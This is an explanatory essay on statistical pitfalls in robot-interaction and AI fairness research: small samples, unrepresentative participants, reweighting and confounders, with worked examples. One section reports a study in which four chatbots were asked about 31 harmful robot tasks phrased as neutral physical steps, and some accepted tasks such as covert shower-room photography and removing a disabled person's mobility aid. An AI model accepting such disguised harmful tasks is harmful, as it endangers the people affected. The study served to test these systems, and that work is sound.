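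Reviews of the field report similar numbers. *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020) counted 805 participants, an average of 44.7 per study, with more than half of them in three unusually large studies. *A Systematic Review of Human and Robot Personality in Health Care*, which appears to cover the same 18 studies, gives an average of 23.8 without those three. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* found an average of about 21 participants, excluding four studies that had 90 to 231. *Small but Fair! Fairness for Multimodal Human-Human and Robot-Human Mental Wellbeing Coaching* (Cheong, Spitale and Gunes, 2024) looked at papers from two conferences between 2021 and 2024 and called a dataset small if it had fewer than 40 people or 500 samples, the medians. Typically 40% to 60% of the accepted papers used small datasets.

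### What is left of forty people

The average collaboration study had about 12 men and 7 women. A study that recruited 40 people in those proportions would have 25 men and 15 women. If a fifth of them were over 60, it would have eight older people, about three of them women. A fifth is a generous assumption, because no sample in the collaboration review had an average age above 43.

The smallest gap that a study can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors. For ratings, such as trust on a seven-point scale, it is convenient to measure the gap in standard deviations, the typical spread of ratings between people:

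smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The last column of the table does the same for success rates, showing how low a robot's success rate with the second group would have to be if it succeeded with 90% of the first.

| Groups within a sample of 40 | Smallest detectable gap in ratings | Success rate distinguishable from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 men, 20 women | 0.9 standard deviations | about 53% |
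| 25 men, 15 women | 0.9 | about 50% |
| 32 younger people, 8 older | 1.1 | about 40% |
| 10 younger women, 10 older women | 1.3 | about 39% |

If a robot works for 90% of men, a study with a typical sample of 40 people can reliably detect a difference between men and women only if the robot fails for at least half of women.

Real differences in how people behave are usually much smaller than these. In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) cite an average correlation of 0.21 across a century of social psychology, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.43 standard deviations between two equal groups. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 85 people per group. With 20 per group, about one study in four would detect it, and an observed gap would have to reach 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, about 50% larger than the true gap.

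Many robot studies raise a harder question, such as whether a robot's apology restores trust more among women than among men. Answering it means comparing the apology's effect in women with its effect in men, and each estimate has its own sampling error. If 40 people are divided evenly into four cells of ten, the standard error of this comparison is twice that of a simple comparison between two groups of 20, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), on how people react when a robot keeps failing, had 54 participants, 14 of them men. The condition that repeated a single type of failure had six people per type, including one or two men on average.

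Letting each person try every version of the robot only helps researchers compare the versions. *Exploring the impact of frequency of robot's proactive utterances* collected two results from each of 16 people. That was enough data to detect a large difference between versions, but not to compare the six women with the ten men.

Video is another way to save money. In *Vid2Real HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 385 people first-person videos online of a robot that needed help getting through a door. They repeated part of the experiment in person with 26 people and got consistent results. Two equal groups from a sample of 385 could reveal a gap of about 0.29 standard deviations. However, a video study only measures how viewers respond to the robot. It can't test whether the robot's camera or microphone works for them, because they never interact with it.

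### Do findings about robots replicate?

Researchers in a large psychology project repeated 100 published experiments and reproduced 39 of the effects. Leichtmann and colleagues looked for similar problems in user studies of robots by comparing research practices, reviewing recent meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) and collecting the first attempts at replication. They concluded that robot studies often have the same weaknesses, including small samples, little theory and missing information in published reports.

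In one of their invented examples, a researcher finds no overall effect, searches for one in many subgroups, and reports an effect that appears only in men over 52 living in Upper Austria.

There is little direct evidence on replication. *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces* explains that repeating another laboratory's study is difficult because laboratories use many different robots, which are often proprietary or expensive. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites a significant effect that did not reappear in a larger sample. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions a failed replication with ample statistical power, which may be the same case.

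*No Evidence for an Effect of the Smell of Hexanal on Trust* reports a study of 90 people, with a plan published in advance, that found no evidence that hexanal, a grassy-smelling chemical, affects trust in a robot. An earlier experiment with 82 people had reported an effect on trust of 0.79 standard deviations when hexanal was hidden under another scent. The researchers in the new study had expected smaller effects with robots, so the original finding may still hold elsewhere.

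The door experiment replicated, but the effect was evidently large. Hauser and colleagues used their online results to set a target of 22 people in two groups. At the usual 80% power, that is enough only if the true difference is more than one standard deviation. Neither the door experiment nor the smell experiment was designed to compare groups of users, so they can't show how often published differences between such groups would replicate.

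### Measuring fairness with three non-White participants

Londoño and colleagues note that fairness is still little explored in robot learning. Cheong and colleagues describe their study as the first on machine-learning bias in human-robot interaction. They used recordings of coaching sessions intended to improve mental wellbeing. Each participant had one session a week for four weeks and filled in a questionnaire about positive feelings after each session. The researchers trained models to predict whether the score was high or low from the participant's face, voice and, in two of the datasets, words.

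| Dataset | Coach | People | Men, women, non-binary | White, non-White | Usable recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFAR-BSFT | Human | 11 | 7, 4, 0 | 8, 3 | 41 |
| AFAR-RC22 | Robot | 26 | 19, 6, 1 | 21, 5 | 100 |
| AFAR-RC23 | Robot | 29 | 18, 10, 1 | 25, 4 | 115 |

Twelve people took part in both the 2022 and 2023 robot studies, so the two datasets cover 43 different people, of whom apparently only six are non-White.

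The study uses two measures of fairness:

equal accuracy = | error rate for the majority − error rate for the minority |

disparate impact = share of the minority predicted to score high / share of the majority predicted to score high

A perfectly even result is 0 on equal accuracy and 1 on disparate impact. Both measures compare only two groups, so they give no separate result for non-binary participants.

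To reduce bias, Cheong and colleagues created artificial recordings of the smaller groups until the groups were balanced. Their method, MixFeat, blends the measured features of two recordings from the same group:

new recording = λ × recording i + (1 − λ) × recording j

The weight λ is drawn at random, separately for face, voice and words. The paper gives its distribution as Beta(0, 1), which is not a proper probability distribution. Its limiting case sets λ to zero every time, which would copy recording j. The researchers probably meant a weight spread evenly between 0 and 1. Either way, every artificial non-White recording in the smallest dataset comes from the same three people.

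Cheong and colleagues report that MixFeat generally beat simple duplication of recordings, and that both methods reduced bias. The paper gives results for 34 combinations of model and input across three datasets. Compared with the original, unbalanced models, MixFeat raised accuracy in 31 of them. It narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women in 19 and widened it in 14. For race, it narrowed the gap in 12 and widened it in 21. The 34 results aren't independent, because they reuse the same few people, but they don't support a claim that MixFeat reliably makes errors more equal.

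The two measures can also disagree completely. For one voice model in the 2022 robot dataset, MixFeat moved disparate impact by race from 1.09 to a nearly perfect 0.99, while the gap in error rates grew from 1 percentage point to 26. A researcher who reported only one measure could present the same change as a success or a failure.

These percentage changes correspond to only a few recordings. In the human-coach dataset, MixFeat cut one face model's racial gap from 23 points to 7. The three non-White participants supplied about 12 recordings, so each recording is worth about 8 points and each person about 33. The 16-point improvement is therefore equivalent to two recordings, or half of one person's sessions. In the 2022 robot dataset, the five non-White participants supplied at most 20 recordings, so the 25-point deterioration is equivalent to about five recordings, little more than one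 person's share.

Cheong and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and chance could explain most of the gaps they report. If a model is wrong about half the time, the racial gap in the 2022 dataset has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, even if every recording is treated as independent. If the model is either right on all of a person's recordings or wrong on all of them, the standard error is about 25 points.

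The models were also poor predictors. About 56% of the recordings in each robot dataset had high scores, so always guessing "high" would be right about 56% of the time. Before balancing, 16 of the 22 models for these datasets did worse than that. Making such poor predictions equally accurate across groups would achieve little.

The scoring may have a more serious fault. On the human-coach dataset, every accuracy before balancing matches a whole number of correct answers out of 41, the number of real recordings, while every accuracy after balancing matches a whole number out of 58. One would expect this if the researchers had expanded the non-White group from 12 recordings to 29, to equal the White group, and then included the artificial recordings in the test. If so, some of the test recordings were copies or blends of recordings that may also have been in the training data, and the gains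 may not carry over to new people.

Cheong and colleagues also recommend recruiting balanced samples, trying several models and reporting several measures of fairness. Recruiting is the most useful, because only new participants can add information about people the model has not yet seen.

### A million trials with 597 faces

In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) used photographs in a simulation instead of human participants. A simulated robot arm stood at a table with an open box and two blocks, each covered with copies of one person's face. The software controlling the arm used CLIP, a model released by OpenAI in 2021 that matches pictures to captions. The commands followed the pattern "pack the doctor block in the brown box", with 62 variations including neutral words, jobs, religions, "criminal" and racial slurs. The arm could make up to three moves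 per trial.

Over 1.3 million trials, the arm put men's faces in the box about 50% of the time and women's about 40%. Among the eight combinations of race and gender, the largest gap was 11.7 percentage points, between Asian men and Black women. The arm chose Black men about 10% more often for "criminal" than for "person", and Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor". It was less likely to choose women of any ethnicity for "doctor".

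The photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers wore matching grey shirts and classified their own race and sex, so the researchers didn't have to guess. The database offered only four racial categories and two sexes. It supplied 597 pictures. The largest group was Black women, with 104 pictures, and the smallest were Asian men and Latino men, with 52 each. As with repeated voice commands, running more trials with the same pictures can't make up for the limited number of faces.

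Hundt and colleagues found significant differences in 27 of the 28 pairs of groups. They must have counted trials rather than faces as their sample, because gaps of about half a percentage point reached significance. If the rate at which the arm chose each face had a standard deviation of 10 points within a group, the 11.7-point gap would still be highly significant after correction for 28 tests, but at least 13 of the 28 gaps would not be significant. Only the large disparities are therefore credible as findings about the groups.

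Hundt and colleagues' definition makes this worse because it counts any statistically significant difference between groups as a malignant stereotype. In a large enough simulation, even a trivial gap could meet that definition. The National Physical Laboratory's rule for police cameras has the opposite problem, since a serious gap could be deemed acceptable if the test is small enough.

The arm also could not meaningfully refuse a request. Hundt and colleagues counted a trial as a successful refusal if the arm did not act on the command, which happened 33% of the time, and pointed out that a switched-off robot would score 100%. But CLIP produces some result for any category a developer defines, as *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) notes, and Hundt and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no existing method that could refuse harmful instructions outright. So the arm was not judging the person or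 objecting to the command, whether or not it moved a block in response to "criminal".

The comparison between groups doesn't depend on whether the software decides to refuse a command. If it had ignored everything related to race and gender, it would have chosen the groups equally often, whatever the command. *Evaluating CLIP* adds some support from other pictures. OpenAI's model sorted 10,000 faces using labels that included crime-related and non-human categories, and it misclassified about 14% of the pictures of Black people and fewer than 8% for every other group.

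The experiment tested one program, in simulation, with pictures instead of people, and both CLIP and the arm's control software date from 2021. It showed that prejudice in a vision model could affect a robot's movements, which was worth knowing before anyone put such a robot in a home. But a buyer in 2026 can't use these numbers to estimate how often a current robot would do the same.

### Robots that take instructions from language models

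Hundt and three other researchers later examined chatbots as robot controllers in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. One experiment gave two language models incomplete sentences, such as a factory robot's statement about how much it trusted a particular person, and recorded the probability of each possible ending. GPT-3.5 usually assigned the harmful endings a probability near zero, but assigned "low" trust a probability above 70% for people described as "mute" or "gypsy".

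Reading the probabilities directly removes one source of chance, because running the same sentence again gives the same answer. But each task used a single sentence, a very small sample of possible wordings, and another phrasing might change the probabilities. GPT-3.5, for example, confidently predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" person but not for a "Romani" one, although both words refer to the same people.

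In the other experiment, researchers asked four chatbots available in December 2023 whether a robot should carry out 31 harmful tasks. They described many of the tasks by their physical steps without naming the harm, for example taking pictures of a shower room every 15 minutes. HuggingChat accepted ten of the tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. All four agreed to take away a disabled person's mobility aid.

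Each chatbot answered the acceptability question once for each task. Since its answers can vary, one run doesn't show how often it would accept. The ranking is also only partly reliable. Copilot's only failure was accepting the mobility aid. Gemini accepted that and two other tasks, while ChatGPT accepted it and seven others. If two chatbots were equally likely to fail, two differences between them would both favor the same chatbot half the time, but seven would all do so less than 2% of the time.

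The researchers' main conclusion did not depend on ranking the models. They considered a model unsafe for general use if it failed on at least one prompt, much as aircraft engineers would stop test flights after a critical part failed in one of the first aircraft. All four models were unsafe by this standard. Companies have since replaced these models many times, so these counts, too, are historical.

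### How to count physical trials

Engineers who compare two control programs on a real robot also work with small samples, because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. Suppose one program succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts and the other in 12. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 48. Reporting that interval is the simplest precaution, and it often shows that an apparent improvement is uncertain.

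A sequential test lets the engineers stop early without raising their risk of a false positive. If they check for significance after each of five equal batches, using the ordinary 5% threshold each time, two equally good programs will appear to differ about 14% of the time. A threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings that risk back to 5%. The engineers can then stop after the first batch if the difference is very large and use the remaining batches to compare programs that are harder to tell apart.

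Blind comparison guards against bias from people who know which program is running. They may place the objects slightly more helpfully for one program or judge its clumsy grasps more kindly. If a computer picks the program at random and hides its choice until the scoring is done, these habits affect both programs equally.

All three precautions would suit comparisons between groups of users, but neither the coaching study nor the face-block study used a sequential test, and the coaching study reported no intervals. To adapt the method, researchers would have to recruit new participants for each batch and count each person once. They could also hide participants' group membership from the person scoring the robot's performance, for example by giving the scorer only the robot's movement logs.

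### What a single failure can prove

The best defence of small studies is that some important claims need only one case. Hundt and colleagues mention near-collisions involving a wheelchair user who travels backwards, pushing with their feet. One such incident proves that an automated vehicle or robot can misjudge this way of moving, and it shows engineers what to look for. A random survey of a thousand people might not include anyone who moves like this.

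Small studies are good at revealing common failures but poor at measuring how often they happen. A study of 20 people has an 88% chance of revealing a failure that affects one person in ten, but an 18% chance of revealing one that affects one in a hundred. If the robot fails one participant out of 20, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 0.1% to 25%.

A small study can show that a problem exists, but it can't rule one out. If all 20 participants had no trouble, up to 14% of people could still be affected. The result also depends on how much testing is done. A tester who tries 10,000 prompts will find faults in almost any chatbot, including one that is much safer than its rivals. One bad answer can therefore be reason enough to keep a system off a robot, but a pass-or-fail rule based on it can't show which of two systems is safer.

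It is easy to confuse evidence that something can happen with evidence that it happens more often to one group. If a robot ignores one of the three older women in a study, the study shows that the robot can ignore an older woman. Three women are too few to show whether it ignores older women more often than other people.

Engineers may be able to get around the shortage of participants by finding out why the failure happened. Once they know that a robot misjudges a wheelchair moving backwards, they can send a wheelchair past it backwards hundreds of times, varying the speed, angle and lighting. Those trials would measure how reliably the robot handles that movement without hundreds of wheelchair users. They would not show how many people move that way or what else might go wrong for them, so the engineers would still need more wheelchair users to try the robot.

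## Who is missing from the test sample, and how does that change the result?

Suppose a company tests a household robot's speech recognition on a million women, with one command from each. The robot understands 92% of women under 60 and 80% of older women. The company recruited through a phone app, so 90% of the women in the test are under 60, and the overall result is

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.8%

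But half of the women who will use the robot are over 60, so the true figure is 86%. With a million recordings, the standard error is only 0.03 percentage points, but that precision doesn't correct for the difference in age between the women tested and the women who will use the robot. A random sample of 60 future users would typically give an estimate closer to 86%.

The error from an unrepresentative sample is

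(share in the sample − share in the population) × difference in performance

which here is 0.4 × 12, or 4.8 points. The number of people tested does not appear in the formula. A skewed sample does no harm if the missing people would have done just as well, but researchers usually have to test some of them to find out.

The same skew can hide a gap between groups or create one. Suppose the robot understands 92% of younger men and women, but 88% of older men and 80% of older women. If half of the men and half of the women who use it are over 60, it does 4 points better for men overall. In a test where 90% of both the men and the women are under 60, the gap shrinks to 0.8 points. Now suppose the robot does equally well for men and women of the same age, but 12 points worse for people over 60. If half of the men tested are over 60 and only a tenth of the women are, the robot will appear to do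 4.8 points better for women.

### Who takes part in robot studies

Robot researchers mostly test people who are easy to reach. Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, reviewed 827 studies from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2022. Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for the people they usually study, who are Western, educated, and from industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Participants in the robot studies were similar. Of the 9,977 whose nationality was known, 79% came from Western countries and 64% from the United States. Americans were about 15 times as common among participants as in the world's population, while Chinese and Indian people were about a tenth as common.

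Those figures come from only 68 studies, because the other 92% did not give the numbers. Reporting was also incomplete for most other characteristics. Only 270 studies made participants' education clear, and the participants were highly educated in 239 of them. The average age was 24 or less in a third of the studies that reported it.

Seaborn and colleagues found that only 39 studies directly reported whether participants had disabilities. Many others excluded some disabled people without saying so, for example by having participants watch a video or walk beside a robot. Twelve studies aimed to develop technology for disabled people but described their participants as healthy, able-bodied or typically developing.

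It is less clear whether men are over-represented. *15 Years of (Who)man Robot Interaction* examined all 684 full papers from the same conference up to 2021 and found that men were over-represented. Seaborn and colleagues, who included short papers, counted 15,523 men and 14,310 women, close to an even split. But those counts cover little more than half of the 55,032 participants in the studies that reported sex or gender. Depending on who the rest were, men could have made up between about 28% and 74% of these participants.

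### Exoskeletons tested on men

The imbalance is much clearer for exoskeletons, devices that people wear to support or strengthen their movements. Fit matters a great deal, and bodies differ in hip width, chest shape and limb length. *Improving research and development of wearable assistive and rehabilitation technologies* (Lorke and Stefanou, 2025) covers 57 recent papers on wearable devices for people with impaired movement. The papers recorded the gender of 370 participants, of whom about 107 (29%) were women. Of the 44 studies that reported gender, 22 tested only men. None of these was described as a study of men, whereas the one study that tested only women was labelled as such in its title. The other 21 studies averaged about five women each, and none of the papers considered gender when analysing its results.

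Some evidence suggests that leaving women out of a test sample can affect the result. In one experiment that Lorke and Stefanou reviewed, women found a commercial leg exoskeleton uncomfortable, and it felt heavier to them than to the men. They also cite a study in which 39% of women and 23% of men gave up using their assistive devices. Poor fit may not explain that difference, but researchers could not have found it in a trial with only men.

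Researchers sometimes choose similar participants on purpose. *A pressure-based motion intention recognition strategy for phase-specific knee exoskeleton assistance* tested its device on 13 healthy male students, who were about 180 cm tall on average. The device helps people stand up from a chair. Choosing similar students reduced the variation between them, and the researchers compared each student with and without assistance. This is a sensible way to test whether a device has any effect. But healthy students don't need help getting out of a chair, and people who do may move quite differently. The paper calls its results preliminary.

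Whether a sample is representative also depends on who will use the device. *Mapping the evidence on occupational exoskeleton use for the workforce in healthcare* (Bhat, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 49 papers on exoskeletons for workers. Where the 37 industrial papers gave participants' gender, samples were typically 80% to 100% male. That may be a fair match for a car factory or a building site, but it is a problem when a hospital or care home relies on the results. Only ten papers covered healthcare and two covered social care, and those two describe the same trial in a Finnish care home. Pooling all 49 papers to compare men with women wouldn't work, because most of the men had industrial jobs and most of the women were nurses or carers.

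Recruiting both sexes for the same task avoids that problem. Wollesen, Gräf and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Differences in Performing an Overhead Drilling Task Using an Exoskeleton*, had 20 women and 16 men drill overhead with and without a shoulder exoskeleton. The sample is balanced but small, so it can reliably detect a difference between the sexes only if that difference is at least 0.9 standard deviations. Small samples may be one reason earlier findings conflict. *Influence of a passive shoulder exoskeleton on drilling performance in women* cites one study that found no sex difference in fit or pain and another in which women faced more barriers to using the devices.

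### Skin images and missing records

Medical image collections are far larger than robot studies, but they can have the same gaps. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* found 21 open collections with 106,950 images. According to NCRI, a British partnership of cancer research funders, only 2,436 of the images came with a statement of skin colour, so nobody could check it for the other 98%. Of the 2,436, ten showed brown skin and one showed dark brown or black skin.

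More recent studies have larger samples, but not always of the under-represented groups. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer* (2026) analysed 17,728 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Dermatologists divide skin into six types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Types V and VI made up 7.9% of the images, with 8 melanoma images for type V and 215 for type VI. A program that recognised all eight type V melanomas could still miss up to 31% of melanomas in patients with type V skin. The jump from 8 to 215 looks odd. The researchers estimated skin type from the lightness of the pixels, so they may have counted some badly lit photographs of paler skin as type VI.

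Fairness research has these gaps too. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer* (2025) used one test set of 603 images, with so few patients of skin types IV to VI that the evaluation covered only types I and II. It therefore offers no evidence about the patients most likely to be missing from the training data.

Readers can't spot a missing group if a paper doesn't describe its participants. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (Otokiti, Shih and Williams, 2025) reviewed about 390 studies of AI for clinical decisions. About 84% gave no racial or ethnic breakdown of the training data, and 31% gave no breakdown by gender. For American studies, the figures were lower, at 44% and 23%. Outside the United States, only about 22 of 326 studies gave a racial or ethnic breakdown. National custom may explain part of that difference, since countries classify race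 and ethnicity differently.

Demographic reporting shows little sign of steady progress. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) examined 268 papers on AI for eye care from mid-2020 to mid-2023. Of these, 46% reported sex, 13% reported gender, and 36% reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. The share reporting race, ethnicity or ancestry was 46% in 2020, 24% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 35% in 2023. Among studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health, the share reporting race rose from 11% to 72% in a year and then fell to 18%, although the 11% was only one study out of nine.

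Studies that collect varied data don't always report results for each group. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* cites a review that found 22 studies whose training data included at least 10% people of colour. None of the 22 reported performance by skin type.

### When a good model scores differently across groups

Pfohl and colleagues argue that even a perfectly representative sample can mislead an auditor, because the best possible predictor, one that gives every person the correct risk based on the available information, can still score differently across groups.

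Suppose a hospital system analyzes how patients walk and flags those likely to fall within a year. In that time, 60% of patients with an unsteady gait will fall, compared with 10% of those with a steady gait. These risks are the same at every age. The system estimates them correctly and flags everyone whose risk is above 50%, which means everyone with an unsteady gait. The age groups differ only in that an unsteady gait is more common among older patients.

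| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteady gait | 20% | 60% |
| Will fall | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 72% |

The system misses 40% of the younger patients who will fall and 10% of the older ones. It also wrongly flags older patients four times as often as younger ones. Yet it treats any two patients with the same gait alike, and its risk estimates are exactly right for both groups. The error rates differ because a larger share of the younger patients who fall have a steady gait, which makes their falls hard to predict.

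An engineer could equalise the true positive rates by making the system ignore a third of the older patients it now flags. Both rates would then be 60%, but older patients would be worse off. A model can therefore have equal rates and still serve one group less well than it could.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a second comparison alongside the ordinary one. The auditor reweights all the patients to match one age group's mix of gaits, then subtracts their score from that group's own score. With 60% unsteady gaits, the true positive rate for all patients is 90%, the same as for older patients, so the difference is zero and gait explains the whole gap.

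The result would be different if older patients fell more often than younger ones with the same gait, perhaps because of medication that isn't recorded in the system's data. A difference would remain after reweighting, and adding each patient's age as an input would improve the system's predictions. Pfohl and colleagues found both patterns in census data from California. People's other characteristics explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted income, but generally did not when it predicted who had public health insurance.

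An auditor should expect equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups when the groups differ only in how common the outcome is, the people who have the outcome look the same in every group, and the model doesn't use group membership. Children and adults in front of a robot's camera don't meet the second condition, because children are smaller.

However, a system that read gaits badly would also get a result of zero if it read them equally badly at every age. The argument assumes that accurate predictions are in patients' interests and that the hospital records falls equally well for everyone. If the hospital overlooks falls among some patients, a model can match the records perfectly and still be wrong about those patients.

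### Why it matters how people got into the data

Selection bias can invalidate even a sophisticated comparison. Suppose a phone app detects 70% of early melanomas and 95% of advanced ones, regardless of skin colour. If 60% of melanomas are early in every group, its true positive rate is 80% for everyone. But suppose an auditor tests it on hospital photographs in which only 20% of the melanomas from dark-skinned patients are early, compared with 60% of those from light-skinned patients. Its measured rate will then be 90% for dark-skinned patients and 80% for light-skinned patients.

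This gap could have two explanations. Dark-skinned users of the app may really have more advanced cancers, in which case the app does detect a larger share of their melanomas. Or they may have just as many early cancers, but doctors failed to notice them and hospitals never photographed them, in which case the gap is false. The photographs alone can't show which explanation is right, so the auditor needs to find out how patients came to be in the collection.

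Pfohl and colleagues work out what happens when someone takes a model that makes the best possible predictions for each group in a biased sample and uses it on the whole population.

| What determines who is in the sample | Risk estimates in the whole population |
|---|---|
| Only group membership, or only characteristics the model can see | Still correct, though average scores may change |
| Only the outcome | Wrong, but equally wrong for people in different groups with the same estimate |
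| The outcome together with group membership or other characteristics | May be wrong by different amounts in different groups |

One of their simulations shows how the last case arises. The sample includes 80% of the people without the outcome in each group, but only half of those with it in the first group and a quarter in the second. If the true rate were 20% in both groups, the sample would show rates of 13.5% and 7.2%. A model trained on that sample would wrongly predict about half as much risk for the second group as for the first, and an audit on the same sample would not reveal the error.

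### Reweighting the people who were tested

If the auditor knows who is under-represented, reweighting can correct the result. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the speech example, younger women get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and older women a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted accuracy is then the correct 86%.

Reweighting makes the result less precise. In a test of 1,000 women, 900 of them under 60, the reweighted result has a standard error of 2.1 points because the 100 older women count for half of it. A test of about 280 women, split evenly between the two age groups, would be just as precise.

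Reweighting also assumes that the older women in the test resemble other older women. A company that recruits through a phone app is likely to reach those most comfortable with technology. If the robot understands 80% of the older women in the test but only 70% of older women in general, the reweighted result is still 86%, while the true figure is 81%. And reweighting is possible only if the company recorded demographic details such as age.

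Reweighting fails completely when a group is missing from the sample, because there are no results to weight. Statisticians use the term positivity for the requirement that everyone in the population has some chance of appearing in the sample. Suppose a quarter of the robot's female users are over 80 and the test included none of them. The other women, with accuracies of 92% and 80%, contribute 66 points to the overall result. The missing quarter could add anything from 0 to 25 points, so the overall accuracy for women is between 66% and 91%. Any more precise figure requires guessing the robot's accuracy for women over 80.

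A test sample with only one or two members of a group is hardly better than one with none. *LesionTABE* (2026) tested a cancer detector on a collection with 1,090 images of malignant lesions, five showing type V skin and one showing type VI. To estimate the true positive rate for a population in which a tenth of patients with malignant lesions have type VI skin, an auditor would have to give that one image a weight of 109. The estimate would then differ by 10 percentage points depending on whether the detector classified that image correctly.

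Pfohl and colleagues avoid extreme weights by reweighting the whole population to resemble the small group. Each person's weight then depends on the probability that someone with their characteristics belongs to the group, which can never exceed one. Reweighting the small group to resemble the population would mean dividing by that probability, so the weights would become enormous when it is close to zero. Pfohl and colleagues also describe a method that compares two groups only where they overlap. This gives a more stable answer but leaves out everyone who has no counterpart in the other group, and the system may serve those people worst.

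### Matching the population or oversampling small groups

It is better to recruit the right people at the start, but who they are depends on the question. A sample that matches the population shows how often a system will fail in use, while one with extra people from small groups gives a better estimate of the gap between groups. The table compares three ways of testing 1,000 people in a case where 5% of users belong to a minority. The true error rate is 10% for the majority and 20% for the minority, or 10.5% overall.

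| Majority and minority tested | Raw error rate | Standard error of the gap | Standard error of the overall rate after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 and 50 | 10.5% | 5.7 points | 1.0 point |
| 800 and 200 | 12% | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 500 and 500 | 15% | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |

An audit using the matched sample would detect a significant gap only about 40% of the time. Moving 150 places in the sample from the majority to the minority raises that to about 90% and barely changes the precision of the overall error rate. Moderate oversampling is therefore the best choice for most audits, if the auditor reweights the overall result. Without reweighting, an auditor using the equal split would estimate the overall error rate at 15%, which is correct only if the minority is half the population.

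*Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a program to sort the pictures in several well-known face collections into ten skin tones and compared the results with an ideal of 10% for each. All of the collections had few faces in the five darkest tones, even two that researchers had built for fairness testing. An equal split is a good target for comparing tones with each other, but it doesn't match the population of any particular country, so the average score on an evenly split collection would not predict how often a product fails there.

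Oversampling a group puts more of its members in the sample, but doesn't make them more representative of the group. If a company recruits 500 older women from computer clubs, few of them will be women who have never spoken to a machine.

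## Is the gap due to the group or to the test conditions?

Even a test that includes the right people can mislead if it observes them under different conditions. Take a pedestrian detector that finds 95% of people by day and 75% at night, whatever group they belong to. Researchers film 80% of one group by day, but only 40% of the other. The totals are

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%

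An auditor who compares only the totals will report a gap of 8 percentage points, although there is no gap by day or at night. Time of day is a confounder, a factor that differs between the groups and also affects performance. The false gap equals the difference in daytime filming (40 points) multiplied by the effect of daylight (20 points). A confounder can also hide a real gap. If the detection rate for the first group were 8 points lower at every hour, both totals would be 83%.

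An auditor who knows when each picture was taken can compare the groups separately by day and at night, or give both groups the same mix of conditions:

adjusted rate = share of day × group's daytime rate + share of night × group's night-time rate

With the same mix of 60% day and 40% night, both groups come out at 87%. This adjustment works only for recorded conditions, such as the dates of NPL's police camera trials.

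### Skin tone and self-driving cars

Some of the most widely reported gaps in AI fairness are in pedestrian detection, and researchers have spent years trying to explain them. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight detectors on 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians from BDD100K, a large collection of American street scenes for training self-driving cars. The pedestrians were grouped by skin type using the same six-point scale as *Gender Shades*.

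The study measured average precision, which rises when a detector finds people and falls when it makes false detections. A detection counts only if the box the detector draws around a person overlaps enough with one that a human annotator drew. With a required overlap of 50%, the average scores were 92.0% for lighter-skinned people and 91.4% for darker-skinned people. At 75%, they were 67.1% and 55.9%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. This is less alarming than failing to detect them, although a car still needs to locate people precisely.

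Wilson and colleagues checked three possible explanations for the gap. One was that darker-skinned people were more often partly hidden. Leaving out everyone who was partly hidden raised both groups' scores, but the gap at 75% overlap grew from 11.2 to 12.5 points.

Another possible explanation was time of day. The gap in daytime pictures was similar to the overall gap. At night, the detector they examined did better on darker-skinned people, but only 15 of them appeared in nighttime pictures. Time of day is unlikely to explain the gap anyway, because about 81% of the lighter-skinned and 83% of the darker-skinned people with a recorded time appeared in daytime pictures.

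The third was that lighter-skinned people dominated the training data. Giving darker-skinned people more weight in training improved the scores of both groups, but a gap of 5 to 6 points remained.

The paper mentions another possible cause only in passing, which is a difference in how the datasets draw boxes. All eight detectors were trained on MS COCO, which treats umbrellas and suitcases as separate objects, while the boxes in BDD100K often include them. A detector could therefore find a person and still lose points because it drew the box differently. If one group carried more luggage, the stricter measure would show a gap unrelated to skin tone. One detector had a gap of 9.5 points after training on MS COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K. Either luggage or chance could explain that difference.

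The sample was too small to support firm conclusions. Wilson and colleagues conservatively calculated that a score for the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. Treating the scores as simple percentages gives a rough 95% interval of 0 to 22 points for the 11-point gap. All eight detectors scored lower on darker-skinned people at 75% overlap, but they were all tested on the same 100 people.

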